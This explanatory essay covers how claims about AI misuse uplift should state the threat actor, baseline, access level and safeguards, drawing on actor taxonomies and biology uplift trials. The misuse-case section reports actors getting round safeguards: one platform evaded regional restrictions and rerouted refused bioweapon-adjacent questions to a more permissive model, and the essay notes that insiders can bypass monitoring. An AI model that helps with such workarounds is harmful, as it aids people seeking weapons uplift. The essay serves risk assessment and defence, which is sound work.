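# Stating the threat actor, access level and safeguards in claims about AI misuse risk

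## What a misuse-risk claim says and leaves out

A misuse-risk claim is a published statement about how much an AI model helps people who want to cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Companies that build large AI models make these claims after testing their models for such abilities. The claims usually appear in a system card (some companies call it a model card or model report), which is released with a new model and describes its abilities, tests and protections. Some companies also publish periodic risk reports that assess all their models and protections together. Companies usually write these documents under a frontier safety framework, a policy that commits them in advance to stronger protections once a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, and twelve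 companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Boiled down, a misuse-risk claim may come to a single sentence: the model gives no meaningful uplift. Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's chance of success, or in the quality of the attacker's work, that comes from having the model. The sentence looks like a fact about the model alone, as a melting point is a fact about a metal. But test results shift with the people in the test, their tools and their time, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns against treating them as "context-free measurements". A reader who wants to know what the publisher of the sentence is committed to has to ask six things:

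- Uplift for whom? The threat actor, meaning the person or group whose attempt the tester has in mind, may be a lone novice or a funded team of specialists.
- Over what baseline? The comparison may be with someone who has only a search engine, or with someone who already has last year's AI models.
- Through what access? The access level is how the actor reaches the model: a chat window, a programming interface (API), a service for training the model further on one's own data, a scheme for vetted users, or possession of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and modify those numbers.
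- With which tools, and how much effort? An actor may type questions into a box, or may build scaffolding, software around the model that lets it plan, call other programs and work through many steps.
- With which safeguards on? Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous content, checks on users, monitoring and bans.
- As of what date? Models, tools and attackers' habits all change after the test.

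Access and safeguards can vary even for one model on one day. The same model may run in a phone app, in a coding tool and behind an API that other companies build on. Each of these is a deployment surface, a product or channel with its own tools and safeguards, so a filter on the phone app may be missing from the API. Testers often use a helpful-only model, a test version without refusal training, because a refusal tells them little about what the model could do if someone got past it. Their results therefore measure the model's ability, while results from the phone app also depend on its safeguards., Treating the first kind of result as a measure of the app's risk overstates the danger of the app, and treating the second as a measure of ability understates the danger of stolen weights.

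Leaving out the test conditions weakens a claim that a system can't be misused more than a claim that it can. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate whether a system can serve a malicious purpose at all from how well it does so. One success is enough to show that it can, but one failure shows very little, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, denied it a tool it needed or stopped after too few tries. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. For example, researchers had found that putting "Take a deep breath" in front of a request improved a model's performance. A failure is stronger evidence if testers have trained the model for the dangerous task, because a model that still fails is unlikely to manage the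 task without that training. Even so, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Uplift, baselines and marginal risk

For one fixed actor with one fixed goal, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

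A model's effect can also be stated as a ratio, P(success with the model) ÷ P(success without it), which can leave the opposite impression from the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a specialist's from 40% to 60%. The ratio is 3 for the novice and 1.5 for the specialist, but the difference is only 2 percentage points for the novice and 20 for the specialist. Estimating harm requires the difference. For example, a 2-point gain across a thousand such novices would mean about 20 extra successes. The ratio alone doesn't give that number, and it is undefined when the chance without the model is zero.

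The ratio does have the merit that it can carry over from one stage of an attack to the whole. Suppose that planning succeeds 20% of the time without the model and 60% with it, that the hands-on laboratory stage succeeds 2% of the time either way, and that the stages are independent (these figures are also invented). The chance of the whole attack succeeding then triples too, from 0.4% to 1.2%, but the 40-point gain in planning shrinks to 0.8 points overall. A tester who measured only planning and reported 40 points would badly mislead anyone who took the figure to describe whole attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own consortium, likewise cautions in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that help with information may not be enough to overcome practical obstacles such as getting into a laboratory or acquiring dangerous materials.

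Neither formula specifies the baseline, or what "without it" means, and changing only the baseline can reverse the conclusion. In another invented example, pairs of biology graduates have six months to complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. With web search alone, 10% of pairs succeed. With web search plus the AI models already on the market, 24% succeed. With the new model, 26% succeed, whether or not they also use the older ones.

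| Baseline (invented figures) | Without the new model | With it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 26% | 16 points | 2.6 |
| Web search plus other AI models | 24% | 26% | 2 points | 1.1 |

Two developers could describe the same model correctly, one writing that it more than doubles the chance of success and the other that it gives no meaningful uplift.

Marginal risk applies the same comparison to society rather than to one actor. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. Estimating it from uplift also requires knowing how many people would try and how much harm a success would do. Researchers have begun trying to estimate it for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses scenarios ranging from phishing to espionage, each with a named actor, target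 and method. It estimates the risk in each scenario first with no significant use of AI, then with every attacker using AI fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts from a baseline, in its case a world without language models, and relies on historical frequencies and case studies for its estimates.

These modellers leave existing AI out of the baseline, unlike the definition just given, which includes it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that organisations use the term widely but inconsistently and share no baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two main options. A pre-AI baseline allows the actor only roughly the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline adds the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers are inconsistent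 in specifying which one they mean. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read thirteen organisations' frameworks (METR's twelve and Shanghai AI Lab's) and found that at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a point of comparison. Microsoft, for instance, counts "currently available open-weights models" among the alternatives an attacker already has.

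There is a decent argument for comparing a new model with those already available. If an equally capable model with weaker protections is already out, one company's restraint may not make the world much safer, and Anthropic and OpenAI both reason roughly this way in their frameworks. But if ten models come out in a row, and each raises the invented graduates' chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before, that chance goes from 10% to 30% without any single release giving meaningful uplift over its predecessor. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. They also remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it may relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing a new model with standard tools such as internet search,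 and not with every available model, since some of those already lack adequate safeguards.

The post-AI comparison helps in deciding whether one more release changes anything, while the pre-AI comparison is the right one for judging how exposed the world has become. A developer can give both, and should at least name the one it used. It should also define "meaningful". The *Intolerable Risk* recommendations take "substantial" to mean greater than detectable, and what a test can detect depends partly on how many people took part. A small trial will miss a modest effect, and its organisers may then honestly report that they saw none.

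### Where the habit of stating conditions comes from

Security engineers have long worked this way in threat modelling, setting down who might attack a system, with what resources and by what route, before they judge whether its defences are good enough. They also share frameworks for describing attacks, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages, starting with reconnaissance, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of tactics drawn from real incidents. Zhang points out that borrowing these frameworks has a limit, because they describe what attackers have already done, whereas a developer about to release a model has to reason about people who haven't acted yet.

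*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the debate over open-weight models, where researchers were drawing opposite conclusions from the same fact. Language models could produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Some researchers took this as evidence of danger, while others concluded that the models changed little because the same information was already on the internet. The paper proposed a six-step analysis in which the analyst names the threat, including the likely actors and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the existing defences; presents evidence of the risk that open models add; considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk; and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

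Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, they noted, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. They attributed much of the disagreement to researchers covering different parts of the analysis under different assumptions. A general verdict on "open models" would have been wrong about one of the two cases they worked through themselves, because they found low marginal risk from open models in automated searches for software flaws but considerable marginal risk in sexual images made without the subject's consent.

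The framework has been influential, but it covers only known kinds of threat and has no step for weighing a release's benefits against its risks. It allows more than one baseline. When the paper compares an open release with a closed one, it includes a check on how well the closed model's safeguards work rather than assuming they do. Practice has lagged behind the framework, and two years later Ziosi and colleagues wrote that most organisations still do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

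### What changed in 2025

When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, they could cite two recent studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. A bare claim of "no meaningful uplift" was then fairly easy to defend, because it was plausibly true for many combinations of actor and access. That changed in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, records that several developers released new models that year with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

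The report describes three cases. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having "High capability" under its framework and applied the matching safeguards, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which is stricter than the protections any of its earlier models had needed. Its tests had not clearly placed the model above the relevant capability threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger Google DeepMind's early warning for chemical and biological risk, which led to further mitigations.

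"We could not rule out uplift to novices" is a weaker claim than "novices get uplift", and the evidence behind it was mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't, found no effect or small and mostly insignificant ones, though with few participants and on models that soon went out of date. In a more recent study, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon, compared with internet access alone. That finding is specific to its access condition, safeguard condition and baseline. It may describe fairly well what a novice would get from similar weights with no filters, but it does not describe what a novice would get from the released product with its filters running.

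Since then, the doubtful cases have come to involve more capable attackers. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Companies now also report actual incidents of misuse of deployed models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), a wire story from September, the company said it had stopped bad actors from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

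Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether dangerous AI abilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly let people with little prior knowledge attempt what they otherwise could not. A test on novices cannot settle this debate, and neither can a claim that does not specify the attacker.

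## Describing the threat actor

"Novice" and "expert" describe how much an attacker knows, but not how much money, time or help they have. "State" instead describes whom an attacker works for, which is a poor guide to capacity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company found on its own service, describes a single subscriber, probably a freelance consultant, who used its model Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards. If a developer wrote that its model gave no meaningful uplift to "individuals", or none to "states", a reader couldn't tell which claim covered that consultant.

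A checkable profile replaces a label with facts that an outsider can compare with the people in a test. Developers' descriptions differ a lot in this respect. Among those Zhang collected, Amazon's framework describes "a non-subject matter expert", while Magic, which builds coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Magic's example may or may not be the right attacker to worry about, but it is specific enough for a reader to dispute.

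### Six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, describes an actor by six attributes, with 29 tiers in total. Each tier has a letter and a number as its code, so P1 is the lowest tier of prior domain knowledge and P5 is the highest.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Redefines what the field thinks possible |
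| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work independently | Intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
| Organisational capacity (C) | One person, or two to four sharing every task | About 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more people, institutional memory |
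| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large facilities, sustained over time | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

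Technical sophistication means skill with AI models and is easy to confuse with domain knowledge. An accomplished hacker who only types prompts into a chat window scores high on domain knowledge but low on technical sophistication. Financial capacity is also easy to confuse with infrastructure, but it covers what the actor could still buy rather than what the actor already controls.

The tiers for money and time are loosely based on records of real attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, which puts them in the third tier, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, which puts it in the fifth. For time, Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases, a fifth of which took ten days or less to plan, and data on computer intrusions,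 where attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. Only the terrorism figures include preparation, so T3 may describe different amounts of effort in claims about biology and claims about hacking. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both sets of figures as rough proxies.

To get from a label to a profile, a developer could work through these steps:

1. Write down what the actor is trying to do. The taxonomy has no place for this, but a "novice" writing a phishing email needs much less than one trying to grow a virus.
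2. Give a tier for each attribute as the actor stands before getting any help from the model.
3. Where the tier is uncertain, or the claim is about a varied population, give a range. T1–T3, for example, covers everyone with a month or less.
4. Turn the codes back into plain facts, such as a degree, a number of people, a sum in dollars and a number of weeks.
5. Fix the profile before the test begins. Zhang compares this with the analysis plans that medical researchers register before they see their results.

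The second step is harder now that attackers use AI to fill roles in their groups. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons and ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Defined roles are characteristic of the third organisational tier, but here Claude filled some of them. If a developer counted those copies as members of the group, the baseline would include the model's help, and the measured uplift would shrink even though the danger had not changed.

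Zhang's own worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher. This person has graduate training in microbiology (P3), works alone (C1), shares a university laboratory (I2), has under $1,000 to spend (F1) and has been pursuing the plan for several months (T4). Zhang codes the researcher's technical sophistication as S2, but the description gives this person minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which is S1. The slip matters if the claim is about an open-weight model. Someone at S2 can run the model privately with no outside filter, while someone at S1 depends on whoever hosts it. With that corrected, the full profile is S1, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4, or in words:

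*One person with graduate training in microbiology, who uses AI only by typing prompts into ordinary products, working alone for one to six months with access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000.*

An outsider can now object that the people in the test did not match the profile, for example because they had only a weekend, had no laboratory training, or had a programmer to help them. The profile also helps in deciding what to test. The researcher it describes already has much of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang expects a model to help more with planning and logistics than by answering factual questions.

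Zhang's second example has the same slip. It describes a criminal gang of five with "intermediate" AI skills, but the gang is coded as S3, the advanced tier. If Zhang can code an actor one tier away from the description, two companies surely can too. Zhang's quality checks cover whether the tiers are distinct and complete, but they don't include having several people code the same actor independently. Until someone tries that, the plain-language version should always accompany the codes.

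The taxonomy also helps find gaps in descriptions that look complete. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives sample wording for a novice threat model. It describes a small group with "no more than a STEM undergraduate degree" and resources worth about $15,000, trying to make one of the agents that US rules control most tightly. This specifies the goal, the money (F2) and, to within about a tier, the knowledge and the size of the group. It leaves out how long the group has, what laboratory it can get into and what it can do with an AI model. The description could fit a group working for three weeks in a garage or one working for three years in a rented laboratory, although the budget would limit how long the group could keep going.

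### Other ways of sorting attackers

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, sorted attackers for another purpose, to work out how well AI companies must protect their model weights from theft. Its five "operational capacity" tiers, as Zhang lists them, start with amateurs. Professionals looking for easy targets make up the second tier, and organised cybercriminals and insiders the third. The fourth covers routine operations by institutions that are among the best at hacking, and the fifth covers the operations that the very strongest of them treat as most important. In the second tier, a single person proficient in information security has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. In the fifth, the equivalent of about 1,000 specialists spend years, and up to $1 billion, on one operation.

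A single number is easier to quote than six, but using one assumes that skill, money and time rise together. The radicalised graduate, with good training, months to spare and hardly any money, is hard to place on such a scale. RAND's tiers are better at distinguishing the most capable actors. Zhang's scales top out at 100 people, $10 million and six months, so a rich sect and a superpower can score nearly the same.

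RAND's tiers also describe the thief, who may not be the person who later misuses the model. Google DeepMind argues in its framework, in a passage Zhang quotes, that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal weights at the level of RAND's third tier. That is reasonable only while whoever does steal the weights keeps them private. A claim about stolen weights therefore needs separate profiles of the thief and the person who misuses the model.

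In the Environment-Threat-Capability scheme, from Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, an analyst states the deployment environment, the threat source (in misuse cases, the actor) and the enabling capability, and considers what the three could do in combination. The lab uses these combinations to set "red lines", which are outcomes it considers intolerable, and "yellow lines", which are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. For example, a lone novice (source) might have an unfiltered open-weight model (environment) that can troubleshoot laboratory work (capability). Changing any of the three makes a new scenario, so it is harder to discuss the actor without considering their access. The lab also applies the scheme to loss of human control, so the threat source may be the AI system itself.

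However, a report can use a scheme that includes the threat source without specifying one. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line, and said that any further claim would require "detailed threat modeling".

The most practical instructions are in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the government standards agency NIST. The draft recommends that developers list threat profiles before training a model. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model abilities relevant to each task, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government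 would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

For chemical and biological risks, the draft separates states from non-state actors and suggests three non-state profiles: an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific expertise, and a lone actor or small group with few resources and little expertise. It assesses each profile on scientific expertise, time, ability to acquire materials, and ability to get and use AI models. These criteria overlap heavily with Zhang's attributes, though the draft sets no tiers.

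It does call for two things that Zhang leaves out, the actors' motives and how many such actors may exist. Zhang's taxonomy covers only capacity. That is a sensible limit for designing a test, since a tester can recruit people with a biology degree but not people who wish to kill. However, an estimate of marginal risk requires more than capacity.

### Large ratios and large differences

The choice of actor also affects which measure of uplift looks alarming. Suppose a novice and a state team attempt the same attack.

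| Invented figures | Without the model | With it | Ratio | Difference | Attempts per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 250 |
| State team | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 points | 10 |

The novice gains far more in relative uplift, which is the ratio, but the state team gains 25 times as much in absolute uplift, which is the difference.

This isn't peculiar to the figures chosen. A probability can't exceed 100%, so an actor whose chance of success without the model is p faces two ceilings:

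largest possible ratio = 1 ÷ p

largest possible difference = 1 − p

The ratio of an actor's chance of success with the model to their chance without it could reach 1,000 if they start at 0.1%, but can't exceed 2 if they start at 50%. If a developer defined meaningful uplift as more than a doubling, it could never find any in a team that already succeeds half the time, however capable the model was. The starting chance also limits a threshold stated as a difference, since an actor who already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

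These ceilings help reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes in its draft that some actors already have a high likelihood of success by certain routes, which makes a model's extra contribution less significant. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) agree that states may get less relative uplift, but argue that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a state has the specialists, proprietary data and advanced laboratories to exploit them. The Institute's point is right for a state reproducing something it already knows how to make, while Chan and colleagues' point applies when the state is attempting something at which it still often fails. A claim about a state therefore needs to specify the state's goal before readers can tell which point applies.

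The number of attempts can reverse the ranking again. If 1,000 novices and five state teams tried, the model would add, on average, four successes among the novices and half a success among the state teams. Novices would account for more of the added harm unless each state success did more than eight times as much damage as each novice success. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for biological attacks, which is a reason to publish both probabilities for each actor, with their uncertainty, and let readers supply their own assumptions about attempts and damage.

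Insiders fit neither row of the table. Take again the two-stage attack in which a model helps only with planning and so triples an outsider's chance of success, from 0.4% to 1.2%. Now give the same help to a laboratory technician who has the equipment, the materials and the practice, and who completes the laboratory stage half the time, where the outsider manages 2%. The technician's chance also triples, but from 10% to 30%. That is a novice's kind of ratio together with a gain twice the size of the state team's, and it comes from someone with no budget and no organisation. (These figures are invented too.)

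The safeguards a claim may rely on are also weaker against an insider. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A scheme that gives vetted biologists a less restricted model would probably admit the technician, whose credentials are genuine. An insider at the AI company might be able to access the model's weights or a helpful-only version of the model.

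The schemes classify insiders differently. Zhang treats an insider position as one way of reaching the second infrastructure tier. RAND groups insider threats with crime syndicates in its third capacity tier, and the NIST draft covers them mainly under theft of the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that insiders belong in any one tier. It applies RAND's five tiers to the theft of AI companies' research know-how. The experts consulted rated human-intelligence operations and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every tier, including amateurs. Those ratings concern research secrets, not laboratories, but they suggest giving insider status its own line in a profile, stating which organisation the person is inside and what they can access.

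### The attackers who turn up

Testers imagined the people in all of these profiles. Anthropic's report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 describes real actors, and those in its five biology cases look little like the novice with a chatbot.

In the first case, a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions served dozens of life scientists, some with military affiliations. One project aimed to enhance the chikungunya virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and the platform's developer then built a way to send refused questions to a competitor's more permissive model. In the second case, a researcher with a credible institutional affiliation exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models,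 and Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical. In the third case, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The last two cases involved work on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes with largely therapeutic aims. One of those researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

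All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The same experiments can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists may not know what their sponsors want. According to the report, the Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. In Zhang's terms, the bird flu researcher would probably score high on domain knowledge, at least I2 on infrastructure and at least T3 on time, which is the same code a public health scientist would get.

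Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to keep novices from information about known weapons, but the observed users were scientists. Their venom and toxin work therefore went ahead largely unimpeded, which the company says was by design. A claim that the classifier works could be true for novices without showing whether it works against these scientists.

The five cases are good evidence that a developer's list should include a profile of the state-linked scientist, but they don't show how many attackers fit that profile or that novices don't matter. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. When it separately swept 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also observes that openly stated malice often indicates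 an unsophisticated actor, and it expects its safeguards to stop most such requests. Novices may therefore be missing from the case studies because their requests were refused. People who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in a company's records at all.

In cyber operations, a developer also can't work out an attacker's profile from the quality of an observed attack carried out with AI, because some of that quality is the uplift the developer is trying to measure. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator each sustained multi-victim campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The company's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

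### Actors between tiers, and mixed groups

Real attackers may fall between the profiles that a developer tests, or combine several of them. A developer might test undergraduates and virologists, find little uplift in either group, and miss a pharmacist working with a friend who can program. RAND partly acknowledges this by describing its tiers as thresholds along a continuum, not separate groups.

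Results for two tiers of actor bracket the chance of success with the model for the tiers in between, on the fair assumption that extra skill and money seldom hurt. If a well-equipped expert team fails even with the model's help, a weaker group will very probably fail too. The same results don't bracket uplift, which can be largest in the middle. With invented figures again, a model might raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for novices, from 5% to 25% for graduates and from 90% to 92% for specialists. A developer that tested only novices and specialists would miss nearly all of the effect. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. People with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

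Mixed groups are easier to describe with six attributes than with a single label. A microbiologist and a programmer working together can be P4 and S3, even though neither has both tiers alone. Taking the highest tier among the members on each attribute assumes that the members cooperate well, so it gives an upper bound on what the group can do. If a dozen customers share a reseller's account, each needs a separate profile because they aren't working together.

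The best answer to the objection is that a profile is meant to limit a claim, not to describe everyone dangerous. If a developer writes that its model gives no meaningful uplift to the graduate researcher described above, a reader can see that the claim doesn't cover the pharmacist, which would be unclear if the developer had written only "novice".

This justifies the wording of a claim better than it justifies a decision to release a model, because the model will reach people whom no profile describes. Zhang's tiers produce 12,500 combinations, and no company will test more than a handful. The NIST draft allows developers to use a representative set of profiles, and asks them to document how they chose them and why they judged the coverage adequate.

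## Matching uplift studies to the threat actor

Once a developer has chosen its profiles, it needs evidence from people who resemble them. Most of the evidence comes from trials on novices, but researchers use "novice" for quite different people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) ran a laboratory trial whose recruits were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave written questions to ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026) had people write attack plans. For the biological plans, they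 required at least one college course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in one.

A study's equipment and time limit should also match the threat actor's. Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory, which an untrained person acting alone would rarely have. They also limited the novices to 156 hours in it, and a determined person might well spend longer.

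### Attack plans on paper

RAND published one of the first controlled trials in January 2024. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used public models from summer 2023, which refused some of their requests.

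In OpenAI's trial, published early in 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain may mean that people who already know a field get more out of a model, but the trial can't confirm that the two groups' gains really differed.

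Both trials tested models that are now about three years old, and results of this kind become outdated quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened considerably. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures that newer models no longer make. Queen and Zou did not rerun uplift trials, but a finding of no uplift may reflect the same kind of failure. A developer who cites RAND's result in late 2026 as evidence about a current model is relying on a test of a very different model.

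Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger plan-writing study at Amazon, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In the biological scenario, 139 people played a lone attacker with $7,500. One group wrote a plan using a search engine, another used an unnamed pre-release model, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

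The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met all three criteria. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, and the result no longer met them. The biological result is compatible with a smaller benefit, or with one that helps people write a plan from scratch but not improve an existing one. "No material uplift" under this rule is still a far better claim than "no meaningful uplift", because readers can see what would have counted.

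On one auxiliary measure, expert graders judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the biological plans it had assisted, which might have alarmed a reader who saw that figure alone. But on average they put the chance that such a plan would end in delivery of a weapon at about 7%, taking the lower of the technical and operational panels' averages.

### Novices at the bench

All of these studies end with a document, and someone has to guess whether it would work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. They tested this in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the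 other five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 with its "deep research" mode.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without it. This difference could be due to chance. If four of the ten were bound to succeed whatever they used, a random split would put at least three of those four in the model group about 26% of the time. After second attempts, the model group's total was four, while the paper inconsistently reports the control group's total as two or three. Experts also guided people who got stuck, so neither group's total shows what novices could do unaided.

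The pilot is more useful for what its observers saw. An earlier version of the test used a multimodal ChatGPT that could take in video and speech. Its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 didn't seem to have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on how a model helps or hinders, and that seeking statistical significance made little sense when people and conditions vary so much.

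Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week trial in summer 2025 at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the trial, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

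The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether people completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

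The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers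 devised it after the trial to cope with the low completion rates.

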